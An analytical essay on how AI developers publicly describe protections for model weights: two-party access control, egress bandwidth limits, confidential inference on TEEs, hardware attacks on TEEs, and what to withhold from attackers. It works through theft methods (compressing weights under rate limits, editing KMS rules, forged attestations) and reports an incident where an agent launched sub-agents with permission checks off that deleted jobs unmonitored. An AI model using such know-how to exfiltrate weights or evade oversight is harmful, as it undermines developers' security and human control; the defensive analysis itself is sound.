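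### Choosing what to claim

A developer publishing its security design has to decide whether to describe its current systems or announce planned ones. Readers of a description of current systems, such as OpenAI's, can't tell when it goes out of date. The August 2026 announcement doesn't specify which parts of the 2024 architecture were replaced, and a reader who finds only the older post may take it for the current design. A date on the page helps a little, but a short note at the top naming the parts that have changed would help more and reveal very little.

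A plan can stay current for as long as its author revises it, but it doesn't show what protects the model weights today. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi called the policy behind the Roadmap "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". Anthropic reserves the right to change its goals, though it says it will try not to weaken them merely because it can't carry them out.

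Anthropic's public archive and dated change log show those revisions, apart from some redactions. The log also records an error that Anthropic corrected on 29 July, after giving the prototype's deadline as 15 September in one place and 30 September in another for almost three months. Readers can use the archive to compare what Anthropic promised in April with what it counted as success in October. The archive lists the moonshot goal as "Completed", a stronger word than the "broadly achieved" used in the explanation beneath it.

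The other decision is how to mark the difference between a running system and a prototype. Both companies mixed the two within a few lines, and only the verbs keep them apart:

| Publication | Wording | What a reader can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, June 2024 | "We adopt a deny-by-default egress policy" | The control was in use, with an unknown number of exceptions |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | "We now require stronger isolation" | The rule was in force, but some work had not yet met the new standard |
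| OpenAI, August 2026 | "We have implemented more controls" | Some network controls were in use, with unknown coverage |
| Anthropic, October 2026 | "have begun putting them into production" | Some controls from the inventory were in use, but not necessarily most |
| Anthropic, October 2026 | "a prototype that runs on production inference" | A trial was under way on a live system, at unknown scale |
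| Anthropic, October 2026 | "We plan to deploy inference systems in isolated environments" | The deployment had not yet happened |

Such distinctions are easily lost when others retell the claims. OpenAI wrote that it had "designed" its network controls so that one compromise would not open a way out. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* dropped that word and reported that OpenAI had reconfigured its network boundaries so that a single compromised workload "cannot" do so. This small change turns an engineering aim into something close to a guarantee. A writer can guard against this by stating each control's status and, where safe, its coverage. "In use on all clusters that hold unreleased weights since August" is much harder to misreport than "implemented", and it commits the company to a claim an auditor could check.

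## Describing controls on access to model weights

Both a developer's staff and the servers that answer its customers need access to the model weights. Developers have published more about staff access, because they can require staff to ask for permission. OpenAI explained in 2024 how its staff request access, and Anthropic has described a similar rule since 2023. Anthropic has also described a cap on how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights, which works even when nobody asks for permission.

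### How OpenAI's AccessManager handles a request

In OpenAI's 2024 account, a researcher who needs a stored copy of an unreleased model first searches an internal service called AccessManager for the storage that holds the weights. GPT-4 then suggests roles, or bundles of permissions, that would give access to it. People who can't find the right role tend to rely on a broad one. OpenAI wanted the suggestions to steer them towards narrower roles, so that someone who needs to read one store doesn't also get permission to change others.

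GPT-4 can suggest roles but can't grant access. The researcher can catch a wrong suggestion, and for sensitive roles, so can the people who approve the request. This is a fairly safe use of a language model, as long as researchers and approvers keep checking its suggestions.

AccessManager then applies the policy for that role, which determines who may approve the request. OpenAI can write a loose policy for harmless data and a strict one for weights. Storage that contains weights requires multi-party approval. Once the approvers agree, the researcher gets access that expires after a fixed period unless someone renews it. An attacker who steals the account months after the project has ended should therefore be unable to use it to access the weights.

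OpenAI didn't disclose how many people must approve access, whether they must come from outside the researcher's team, how long a grant lasts or how renewal works. If researchers can easily renew their own access, expiry adds little protection.

Approvers may also become careless. Anthropic has seen this with Claude Code, its programming tool, which asks users to approve some commands before it runs them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) judged this check weak against even simple attempts to make a command look relevant to the task. The likely reason was that nearly all the commands people review are harmless. Requests for weights are presumably rarer and get more attention, but someone who has approved fifty legitimate ones may not check the next one carefully. Neither company has published the share of requests that approvers refuse, which would be useful evidence.

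### Two-party control at Anthropic

Anthropic calls multi-party approval with two people "two-party control". In its 2023 proposal, Anthropic compared the idea to a vault that opens only with two people's keys, and noted that manufacturers, food producers and financial firms use similar checks. It wanted the rule to cover every system used to develop, train, host or deploy a frontier model, and argued that even young labs without a large company's resources could adopt it.

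In the same post, Anthropic recommended two existing sets of practices for writing and releasing software securely, SSDF and SLSA. It argued that the practices would carry over because producing a model is almost identical to building software. Used together, they would create a chain of custody linking a deployed model to the company that made it.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes two-party control as a working system. An employee who needs the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's authorisation at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. An attacker therefore needs more than one stolen account, and the security team has to monitor fewer people with live access.

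The 2025 description applies only to employees who need access to model weights, while the 2023 proposal applied to every system involved in making and running a model. By February 2026 Anthropic had widened the description to "model weights and other sensitive resources", without naming the other resources. It also added a footnote about two-party control and redacted part of the footnote on public safety grounds, so readers can't tell whether the missing text describes a weakness.

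### Protecting the approval system

A thief may try to bypass the approval system, for example by running malicious software on the laptop of someone who already has access. Anthropic defends against this with binary allowlisting, which lets only pre-approved programs run on staff devices. In 2025 Anthropic said that this, combined with software that monitors for intrusions, blocks "less sophisticated malware". The limited claim is appropriate because a skilled attacker can often misuse an approved program.

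Someone could also get around a rule requiring a second approver by changing the code that enforces it. Anthropic's change-management rules require extra reviews for some changes to the repositories that hold weights and security infrastructure. Every change must carry a cryptographic signature showing whose key signed it, and a named team is responsible for each critical part. Claude helps review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files, so that the reviews don't slow engineers much. Anthropic now counts a compromised AI agent among the threats to its code, so it would help readers to know which changes a person still has to check.

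The February 2026 report lists ten "notable" controls. Besides two-party control, binary allowlisting, central monitoring and the cap on outgoing data, they include the following:

| What a thief might try | Control |
|---|---|
| Capture a password with a fake login page | Hardware security keys that work only on the genuine site |
| Log in from an unapproved computer | Only approved, company-managed devices can log in to systems that contain weights |
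| Use stolen credentials from the thief's own network | Sensitive systems refuse operations from unapproved network locations |
| Keep using a stolen privileged cloud account | The account must log in again every hour |
| Copy the weights to outside cloud storage | Cloud rules block writing them outside Anthropic's security perimeter |
| Start in a less sensitive system and move across | Separate networks for systems of different sensitivity |

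Most of these controls appeared in the 2025 report in some form, so the newer list mainly adds detail, such as the one-hour limit. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security practitioner's reading published on ai.rud.is, reports that the August 2026 edition listed the same ten controls. Anthropic redacted its caveats to six of them, and the public version doesn't identify which six. So Anthropic hasn't publicly replaced the 2025 measures, and the extensions it has announced are mostly goals, including a "platform security" goal added in October 2026 as it ran more of its own hardware.

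### Limiting how fast the weights can leave

Requiring a second person's approval for access doesn't stop an intruder who takes over a server that already has the weights loaded, because that server can't wait for approval every time a customer asks a question. An egress bandwidth limit helps because it caps how fast data can leave the secure environment, whoever is sending it. OpenAI's allowlist restricts which network destinations data can be sent to.

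Limiting outbound bandwidth makes model weights harder to steal because the weights are much larger than the text sent to customers. When Anthropic announced ASL-3 in May 2025, it described most of its controls as established practice elsewhere, but this one as more specific to protecting weights. It called its version "preliminary".

The minimum time needed to steal a file is its size divided by the permitted transfer rate. One terabyte (TB) is 8 trillion bits, so transferring it at 10 gigabits per second takes 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes. The table shows how long the transfer takes at lower rate limits, and how much time a thief saves by compressing the file to a quarter of its size.

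| Permitted rate | 1 TB of weights | The same weights compressed to 250 GB |
|---|---|---|
| 10 Gbit/s | 13 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 100 Mbit/s | 22 hours | 5.6 hours |
| 1 Mbit/s | 93 days | 23 days |

These rates are illustrative. Anthropic published no figure for its own limit in the ASL-3 report, the announcement or the February 2026 Risk Report. It gives the size of its weights only as "multi-terabyte".

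A thief can realistically compress a model to a quarter of its size, because developers often store each weight as a 16-bit number and the thief can round it to 4 bits before sending the file. The rounded model usually performs somewhat worse, but a thief may not mind. Anyone setting a limit should therefore base it on the smallest copy worth stealing. A 4 TB model compressed this way takes as long to steal as the uncompressed 1 TB model in the table.

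A company can't set the limit below what its legitimate traffic needs. Suppose a service sends its customers a million tokens per second, at about four bytes of text each. That is 32 megabits per second, and a lower limit on the whole service would delay people's answers. At that rate, a terabyte takes just under three days to leave, and the compressed copy takes about 17 hours. Images, files and network overhead raise the minimum limit further. A thief who used all of this capacity would crowd out customers and probably be noticed, so the capacity a thief could realistically use is the gap between normal traffic and the limit. A research cluster could have a much lower limit because it serves no customers.

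The effect of a limit on outgoing data also depends on whether it applies to each machine or to the whole environment. If a thousand servers may each send 1 megabit per second, an intruder needs 93 days to move a terabyte from one server, but a little over two hours using all of them.

Anthropic offers its models through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services as well as directly, so it must have some way of moving multi-terabyte weight files to the machines that run them. A thief who can use that route avoids the limit on transfer speed, and Anthropic's public accounts don't explain how the limit applies to these transfers.

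A limit on how fast data can leave the network only slows a theft, giving someone time to notice it. If a security team needs a week to detect a slow leak, protecting a terabyte of weights requires a limit below about 13 megabits per second, or about 3 if the thief compresses the file. In 2025 Anthropic expected to reach rates "over time" at which a thief would struggle to finish before being detected, which implies that it hadn't reached them yet. In February 2026 it said the limits make large thefts "more time-consuming and detectable", which would be true of almost any limit. RAND's SL4 benchmark includes limits enforced in hardware. Anthropic describes its own as "network-level restrictions", so it is unclear whether an intruder who took over the network equipment could remove them.

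To set the limits, Anthropic had to find out what data was leaving its systems and why, and it said this improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks even before the limits were tight. It also saw the limits as preparation for one day keeping weights on networks with no outside connection.

### Whom the ASL-3 controls are meant to stop

Anthropic specified which attackers its ASL-3 security was for:

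| Group | Covered | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Non-state outsiders | Hacktivists, criminal hackers, organised cybercrime, terrorist organisations, corporate spies | About ten groups with state-level resources that can build new attacks from unknown software flaws |
| States | Broad attacks that don't single out Anthropic | Programmes that specifically target Anthropic, for example with new attack methods or by recruiting its staff |
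| Insiders | Staff with no access to systems that process weights | Staff who have lasting access or can request temporary access, and insiders working for a state |

Anthropic calls the excluded staff "sophisticated insiders", but it defines them by their access rather than their skill. A researcher who can request the weights counts as sophisticated even if unskilled, while a skilled hacker in the sales department doesn't. The ASL-3 standard therefore doesn't promise to stop anyone who can use the two-party control system to request weights, and the control shouldn't be read as a claim that Anthropic is secure against its own researchers. It still makes it harder for such a person to act alone, and it hinders an outsider who has stolen that person's login.

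The definition also allows for staff with persistent access, which the 2023 proposal would have abolished for critical systems. Anthropic doesn't disclose whether it has any such staff.

Some of these exclusions were new when Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025. According to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". On 14 May, it extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. Some critics dispute that Anthropic met even the narrower standard that resulted.

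Anthropic defended the change by noting that ASL-3 is mainly meant to prevent people with basic scientific training from using a model to make chemical or biological weapons. That danger grows with the number of people who can use a model without its safeguards. Anthropic thought many people were more likely to gain such access through a widely shared way around the safeguards than through theft, and that the few employees able to steal the weights added little to the risk. The first point is plausible, but the second is weaker because a single employee who posted the weights online would give everyone permanent access to a model without safeguards.

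The exclusions also mean that ASL-3 isn't equivalent to RAND's SL3, despite the matching numbers. RAND's level covers disgruntled employees and doesn't exempt those who work with the weights.

According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic was writing by August 2026 that no frontier developer, including itself, could stop the excluded attackers. It expected the problem to get harder because new computing capacity was coming online at providers with uneven security. Anthropic was also making its models harder to misuse through ordinary accounts, which makes stealing the weights more attractive by comparison.

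The Responsible Scaling Policy recommends much stronger protection across the industry once AI can automate the work of top research teams. It calls for security roughly in line with SL4 and for controls that restrict even the chief executive. Anthropic doesn't commit to meeting these recommendations alone. Its nearest concrete step against insiders is a Roadmap goal called "eyes on everything", with a target date of 1 January 2027. Anthropic would keep central records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by staff or models.

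### Why the number of controls says little

Anthropic's ASL-3 report refers to "more than 100 new controls". The accompanying announcement says the approach "involves more than 100 different security controls", which could include older ones. Even an exact count would depend on how the company divided its work. A rule that staff must use security keys could count as one control, or as one for each system that enforces it.

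A count of controls also doesn't show where each one works. ai.rud.is describes a case from the August 2026 report in which an Anthropic employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic wasn't logging that employee's use of AI, and its automated monitoring didn't cover it. Old instructions led the agent to start further agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted a large number of other jobs. Anthropic learned of the problem from the deletions. It believed the agent had made a mistake, but it had no monitoring record to check.

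Another failure shows that a safeguard can be on for one group of users and off for another. For eleven months from May 2025, outside contractors who rated Claude's answers used the model without the filters that block help with biological weapons. The Next Web reported this in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the log of what they would have caught. These filters guard against misuse and don't protect the weights, but an inventory of safeguards would have listed them as present the whole time.

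Readers need to know a control's coverage to judge it. For two-party control, this would mean what share of the storage holding weights is protected by it, including storage at cloud providers, and how many people can reach weights by any other route. For an egress limit, it would mean which environments it applies to and what traffic it exempts.

Exceptions matter just as much, because an attacker needs only one. In 2025 Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" among its next steps, which confirms that some existed when it activated ASL-3. It also wanted better figures on how quickly staff closed them, but it has published neither those figures nor the number of exceptions.

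Test results would show whether the controls work against someone trying to defeat them. Anthropic wrote that outside audits of its early ASL-3 design had produced "important suggestions" for improvement, but didn't describe them. OpenAI wrote that a leading security consultancy had tried to break into its research environment, but didn't say whether it succeeded.

Anthropic has since moved away from fixed lists, which its current policy describes as "overly rigid" for future models. The policy instead calls for a strong argument that the developer can stop particular attackers. This should produce better security than a checklist, since a company can replace a control that no longer helps. It also makes failure harder to spot, because outsiders can notice a missing listed control more easily than a weakened argument.

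Anthropic has published more useful evidence about a different control. In February 2026 it disclosed that an AI supervisor checked at least 10% of the code edits and commands that Claude Code produced for more than 90% of the company's employees. In tests on simulated attacks, the supervisor caught 91% of 187 cases in one set and 98% of 46 in another. Anthropic also said it hadn't tested the filter that removes the supervisor's false alarms, so the whole system may catch a smaller share of attacks than the supervisor alone. It has published nothing comparable for two-party control or its egress limits.

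## Describing confidential inference

In May 2024, OpenAI proposed keeping model weights encrypted until they reach the chip that runs the model, normally an accelerator such as a GPU. This would help where approval rules and egress limits are not enough, because an intruder who took over the server would find the weights only in encrypted form.

Confidential inference requires an accelerator to prove that it is genuine and unaltered, which is called attestation. The accelerator also needs its own cryptographic identity, so that a developer can encrypt model weights for particular chips. OpenAI hoped that only GPUs belonging to authorised parties could then decrypt the weights, and that customers could encrypt their questions for the specific GPUs that would process them.

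OpenAI didn't claim confidential computing on GPUs was ready. The first GPUs with these features were just reaching the market. Similar features on ordinary processors had "had their share of vulnerabilities", and OpenAI expected the GPU versions to have flaws too. Its other five measures were stronger isolation of networks and cloud customers, tighter data-centre security, audits designed for AI, the use of AI in cyber defence, and research into overlapping controls that still protect the system when one fails.

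The proposal did not specify how an accelerator would get the decryption key or who would decide whether to release it. Thirteen months later, Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) answered both questions in a 32-page reference design.

### Three parties that don't trust one another

The design involves a model owner, a data owner and a service provider. The model owner, usually the company that trained the model, wants to hide the weights and architecture from the other two. The data owner is the customer, who wants to hide questions and answers from the other two. The service provider, often a cloud company, owns the machines. It has no secrets to protect in this design, but it wants to assure the others that it can't read theirs.

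Confidential inference would let a developer run its model in another company's cloud, or on a customer's premises, without giving the host a readable copy. Without it, a developer that rents computers has to trust the provider with its most valuable file, the model weights.

Homomorphic encryption could avoid decrypting the weights because it allows calculations on encrypted data, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged it too immature for the scale and speed of AI inference. Other cryptographic methods are also slow. MIRI, a research institute that studies AI risk, estimates in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* that proving mathematically which model produced an output causes a slowdown of several orders of magnitude.

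The design therefore relies on trusted execution environments (TEEs). The hardware keeps a TEE's memory out of reach of every other program, including the operating system, and turns off debugging tools that could reveal its contents. When a program starts in the TEE, the hardware also produces the attestation by computing and signing a fingerprint of the program's code, a short value that changes if the code does. Someone can then remotely compare this fingerprint with that of a program they have already approved.

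An attestation shows which program is running, but not whether the program is safe. If the approved program has a fault that leaks the weights, it will still pass attestation.

A system can hide the customer's data without hiding the weights, or hide the weights without hiding the data. For example, a customer might send encrypted questions that the cloud company decrypts and passes to a TEE that protects only the weights. To hide the questions as well, the customer has to encrypt them so that only the TEE can read them. A company that advertises "confidential inference" should therefore specify whether it protects the customer's data, the weights, or both, and from whom.

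### The three components

The inference service runs the model in a program inside a TEE. This program, often called an enclave, decrypts the weights and the customer's question and produces an answer. It has no network connection of its own and communicates through a single channel with ordinary programs on the same machine, which start it, fetch the encrypted weights and relay its messages. The service provider runs those ordinary programs, and the design assumes that an attacker may control them completely.

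All three parties need to inspect the enclave program, and anyone with a copy could reverse-engineer it, so the model owner can't keep secrets in it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a general-purpose loader that receives the weights and architecture only once it is running. The same loader can serve many models and shouldn't need frequent changes, which saves work because each new version needs a fresh inspection.

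Model provisioning encrypts the finished model, after which the developer can keep the file in ordinary cloud storage because a thief who took it could not read it. A model trained outside a TEE is more vulnerable before this step, while it is still readable. The developer can harden the servers involved and destroy the readable copy immediately after encryption, or it can train the model inside a TEE from the start. Destroying the copy would be awkward for a company whose researchers still want to study or improve the model.

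The build environment is where engineers turn source code into the enclave program. An attacker who alters the program there can place malicious code next to the decrypted weights. If the developer approves the altered version, the malicious program will pass attestation. The design calls for source code that the parties can audit and a way to check that the finished program matches it, such as a reproducible build. Otherwise, whichever party builds the program could add a leak that the others can't see.

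Outside software brings the same danger, so the paper advises starting from an empty image and adding only what the enclave needs. It cites a 2016 conference talk about Intel's SGX, an earlier TEE technology. The speakers showed that developers were downloading enclave-building tools over an unencrypted connection, so someone on the network could have replaced them with malicious versions.

### Bringing accelerators inside the boundary

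TEEs first developed on the main processor, and accelerators are separate devices. The weights have to travel between the two, and an accelerator has its own debugging features that could expose them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two approaches.

One design uses an accelerator with built-in confidential computing, such as Nvidia's H100. In the strictest version, only the accelerator can obtain the decryption key. The main processor forwards encrypted data that it can't read, so it doesn't need a TEE. This version most closely matches OpenAI's proposal. In a looser version, a TEE on the main processor decrypts the weights and re-encrypts them for the accelerator. The weights are then readable in two places, and a flaw in either could expose them.

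*Mind the Trust Gap* (2025), by Stanford's Hazy Research group, describes some of the work involved in building a private chat between a laptop and an H100 in the cloud. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite it. The confidential features of the chip and its host processor didn't protect messages in transit. The group found no ready-made code to do this, so it built its own three-layer protocol. The prototype showed that the parts could work together in 2025, though on a far smaller scale than a commercial service.

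The other approach attaches an ordinary accelerator to the main processor's TEE. Hardware can block every other program from reaching the accelerator, or the designer can treat an entire virtual machine as the TEE, with the accelerator inside it. The second option is simpler, but it brings in an operating system and services that might have flaws. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this approach "is not airtight" because the data crosses to the accelerator unencrypted. It mostly suits developers whose accelerators lack confidential features.

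### How the enclave gets the decryption key

When an enclave starts, it can fetch the encrypted weights but can't read them. A key management system (KMS) elsewhere holds the decryption key, and has to decide whether the program asking for it is the approved one. The exchange works as follows:

1. The enclave creates a fresh pair of keys. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a message, but only the private key, which stays in the enclave's memory, can decrypt it.
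2. The hardware signs an attestation that contains the fingerprint of the enclave's code and the new public key. The enclave sends it to the KMS.
3. The KMS checks that the signature comes from genuine hardware and that the fingerprint belongs to an approved program.
4. If both checks succeed, the KMS encrypts the decryption key with the enclave's public key and sends it back.

The enclave decrypts the reply with its private key and then decrypts the weights. The programs on the host relay every message but can't read the reply.

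The public key has to be inside the signed attestation. If the enclave sent it separately, an attacker on the host could substitute their own, and the KMS would encrypt the reply for the attacker. The key also has to be fresh. An attacker who sends the KMS an old attestation gets a reply that only the old enclave's private key could open, and that key disappeared when the enclave shut down.

Developers often use envelope encryption, which has two layers of keys. One key encrypts the weights, and a second key, which never leaves the KMS, encrypts the first. The enclave sends the encrypted first key to the KMS along with its attestation, and the KMS decrypts the key and returns it. The KMS therefore never has to process terabytes of weights.

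Customers can protect their questions in a similar way. A customer's software checks the enclave's attestation, takes the public key from it and encrypts the question so that only the enclave can read it.

SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (July 2026) reported research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on attested TLS, a protocol that combines attestation with an ordinary encrypted connection. A customer's software could verify a genuine TEE and still send its data to a different, malicious machine. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. The systems affected included the one Meta uses to process WhatsApp messages privately. In the 2025 design, the KMS encrypts its reply with a key from inside the attestation, so it doesn't rely on the connection alone. "Verified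 by attestation" could describe either arrangement, so a published design needs to specify which key the sender uses.

### Where to keep the KMS

With a KMS, a thief no longer needs to obtain the decryption key. It is enough to be someone the KMS's rules allow to decrypt, or someone who can change those rules.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of a developer that hosts its model at Amazon and uses Amazon's KMS. An attacker takes over the developer's administrator account, finds the encrypted weights in storage and identifies the key that protects them. The attacker then edits the KMS's rules to allow decryption from the stolen account, and can decrypt the weights without breaching the TEE.

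The paper compares three places to keep the KMS:

| Location of the KMS | What the stolen administrator account allows | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud company's own service | The attacker can change the rules and decrypt the weights | The cloud company could also use it to decrypt them |
| A separate machine that the developer controls | The attacker can take the encrypted weights but can't change the rules | The developer has to build a secure KMS and protect its connection to the enclave |
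| Inside the TEE | The attacker can take the encrypted weights, but the key never leaves the TEE | The KMS is hard to build and may lose its keys when it shuts down |

The cloud company's key management service (KMS) is the easiest to use, and some versions can already check attestations. But it undermines the promise that the cloud company can't read the weights, because the company has physical and network access to the KMS. The developer has to depend on the company to restrict its own staff. Amazon designed its Nitro servers to give its operators no access to customers' data, included that guarantee in its service terms, and had an outside firm examine the claim. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that outsiders can find such restrictions difficult to verify.

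RAND's top two levels, SL4 and SL5, call for a key generated and stored inside the TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that this effectively requires the KMS to be inside the TEE too. A state attacker could plausibly steal an administrator's login or recruit someone at the cloud company, but neither would be enough to obtain a key that has never existed outside the TEE.

Some current TEEs have no permanent storage and no confidential way to recreate the same key after a restart. One workaround is to leave the KMS running permanently, with the key in its encrypted memory. A power failure could make the encrypted weights unreadable unless the developer has a second copy of the key or the weights. Any second copy needs equally good protection.

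Wherever the KMS is, the paper recommends logging every time it is used to decrypt weights. For especially risky models, the paper suggests keeping the KMS offline except when an enclave has to load the weights. A server needs the key only then, so a developer could require multi-party approval each time it connects the KMS.

### Risks from suppliers and risks from mistakes

Pattern Labs and Anthropic separate systemic risks from introduced ones. Systemic risks come with the components a developer buys. They include flaws in processors and accelerators, tampering at a supplier, advances in code-breaking, and theft of the keys that sign attestations. A developer can install patches quickly but can't remove these risks. For SL5, RAND recommends a team of experts who look for unknown flaws in such components.

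Introduced risks come from the way the developer assembles and runs the system. The paper's examples include the following:

| Mistake | Possible result |
|---|---|
| The enclave can run in debug mode and still get the key | An attacker can watch it work and read the weights |
| Too many people can edit the KMS's rules | Any one of them, or a thief with that person's login, can decrypt the weights |
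| The KMS still accepts a retired enclave with a known flaw | An attacker can run the old version and exploit the flaw |
| One key encrypts too many copies of the weights | The amount of data may exceed what the encryption method can safely handle |

Someone who steals the encrypted file may keep it until a way to decrypt it appears. Encryption in storage may therefore only delay access to the contents, so a developer still has reason to restrict who can copy the file.

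Separating systemic risks from introduced ones helps reviewers judge a published design. A reviewer can find many introduced risks by reading the design and testing the system, but evidence about systemic risks mostly comes from suppliers and from researchers who attack their products. The categories overlap because the developer decides which processors to use and where to put them, and choosing a processor with a known weakness is as much a design decision as writing the KMS's rules.

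The paper covers only inference, not training, fine-tuning or research on a model's inner workings, so a developer could follow the design perfectly and still have readable weights in its research clusters. It also excludes backups, although Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that an insecure backup could defeat the rest of the system.

The paper also leaves out the links between accelerators, a large omission because frontier models are usually too big for one accelerator. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), Nvidia's confidential mode now encrypts NVLink, the company's connection between GPUs, as well as the link to the main processor. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also mention InfiniBand, another high-speed connection, which NVLink encryption doesn't protect.

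### Attacks on TEEs

The paper borrows its general threat model from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group. The consortium aims to make breaking a TEE "not an economically or logically viable attack", but doesn't promise that a TEE is unbreakable.

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) note that earlier work put the price of equipment for spying on a server's memory at about $170,000. They built theirs for under $1,000 from second-hand parts. The device, called an interposer, sits between the processor and its memory and records the encrypted data that passes between them. The processors they tested always encrypt identical data at the same memory address in the same way, so the researchers could recover secrets from the resulting patterns.

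The researchers extracted a key from an Intel machine with a fully up-to-date security status. The key let them sign false attestations. They also passed Nvidia's confidential computing checks while running programs outside any TEE.

A false attestation defeats the key exchange at its third step. If a KMS accepts any genuine Intel processor, an attacker could use a key extracted from one machine to impersonate an approved enclave, and the KMS would send the attacker the decryption key. The compromised machine wouldn't have to belong to the developer or its cloud provider. The attacker would still need the encrypted weights, but the 2025 paper assumes attackers can reach the storage that holds them.

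*TEE Anchor* (2026) attributes this attack, and another from 2025 called Battering RAM, partly to the repetitive encryption, and concludes that a fix requires new hardware. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that an update couldn't fix the problem in existing processors. Manufacturers had accepted weaker encryption to raise the maximum protected memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. Large AI models need that memory, so developers can't easily go back to the older, stronger design.

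The next attack, described in De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues' *DDRop* (2026), was even cheaper. It uses an interposer built from $159 of parts to make a processor treat old data as current. The attack interferes with protected virtual machines on Intel and AMD servers, and on Intel's it can also forge attestations. The attacker needs one brief visit to install the device and can do the rest through software. The researchers say the people who might get such access include data-centre technicians, anyone who handles the hardware in transit, and authorities with legal powers. The Hacker News reported in *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) that DDRop was the first attack of its kind to tamper with DDR5, the memory in current cloud servers, rather than only observe it.

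Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) had already confirmed in October that the company still considered physical attacks of this type out of scope. That same month, AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gave the same reason for planning no mitigations. The Hacker News' *New TEE.fail Side-Channel Attack* (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside research.

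The manufacturers' position is consistent, but it leaves AI developers partly unprotected. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a technical primer, explains that the threat model treats the company running the server's software as untrusted and the company physically hosting the server as trusted. In the cloud, these are usually the same company. SEV-SNP therefore protects a developer if hackers take over the cloud company's software, but not if the company, or a technician acting alone, physically tampers with the machine. OpenAI's 2024 proposal also called for protection against unauthorised data-centre technicians.

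RAND's benchmark for SL4 and above also requires a TEE with protection against physical attacks. Intel and AMD don't promise that protection for these products, so the data centre has to provide it. *TEE Anchor* notes that tightly guarded sites are more resistant because the attacker has to install a device on the machine. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, concludes that users have to evaluate a TEE's surroundings separately from its attestation. A published design that relies on TEEs is therefore incomplete unless it describes who can physically access the servers.

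Chuang and colleagues suggest releasing secrets only to particular processors known to be in secure places. This would block a false attestation made with a key from another machine, but it would not stop an insider who tampers with an approved one. OpenAI proposed something similar for GPUs in 2024. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that OPAQUE published an open standard for tying weights to approved hardware in September 2026, but that its public demonstration used synthetic evidence.

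Some attacks don't need physical access. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with Fabricked* describes one that lets a malicious cloud host read and change protected memory on AMD servers and forge attestations. *Mior* (2026) achieves much the same result by a different method, and *SKYFALL* extracts data from protected virtual machines through the processor's cache. AMD's technology is supposed to prevent attacks like these, and AMD assigned SKYFALL an official vulnerability number. When a manufacturer fixes such a flaw, a developer can set its KMS to refuse machines without the update. That rule wouldn't have stopped TEE.fail, which worked on an up-to-date machine.

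### What the companies actually run

Pattern Labs and Anthropic don't say in the paper whether Anthropic runs all or any part of such a system. Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, announced the paper as research that was a step "toward a future" in which developers could deploy models this way.

Anthropic's other publications don't settle the question. None of the ten notable security controls it listed in February 2026 was a TEE, and the two projects it announced in April did not include its proposed study of confidential computing. Anthropic may still use TEEs for some of its inference. An outsider's forecast, *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, calls it "likely" that Anthropic is building a system of this kind and gives a roughly 70% chance that both Anthropic and OpenAI will launch one by mid-2027.

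OpenAI has been no clearer about its own proposal. Its *Security on the path to AGI* mentions "cryptographic protections" only in general terms, and the encryption listed in its Frontier Governance Framework doesn't require a TEE.

Cohere, which sells AI models to businesses, is much more definite. Its *Confidential Computing Primer* describes a product, Model Vault Encrypted, that runs inference inside a confidential virtual machine and uses a separate Intel service to check its attestations. A customer can ask to see those attestations and could hold Cohere to its claim if they were missing.

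## Deciding which details to withhold from attackers

OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledge leaving details out of their security publications, but neither has published the method it uses to choose them. A writer can make most of these choices by asking four questions about each detail in a draft:

1. Could an attacker learn it cheaply elsewhere? Leaving out something that any visitor can see on the company's login page protects very little.
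2. How much work would it save an attacker? The name of a cloud provider might save an afternoon, while a list of every address that a research cluster may contact could save weeks of probing.
3. Does the control still work once an attacker knows about it?
4. Which reader needs it? If only an auditor does, it can go in the auditor's version.

The third question usually matters most. Cryptographers have long designed ciphers to stay secure when an enemy knows everything about them except the key, and some security controls share this property. An attacker who learns that two people must approve each request for the model weights still has to deceive or recruit the second person. But if an alarm sounds when an account opens fifty files in an hour, an attacker who knows the threshold can avoid the alarm by opening only forty-nine. A threshold like that doesn't belong in a public document. Secrecy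 is a weak defence, though, because staff leave and documents leak, so the developer should also add a control that doesn't depend on it.

Some details would not weaken a control if published, but would still save an attacker real work. The writer has to decide whether public readers need the exact detail or only a general description. For example, another lab can learn from a design that isolates each risky program with an extra kernel without knowing which product provides it, although the product's name would also save that lab's engineers some searching.

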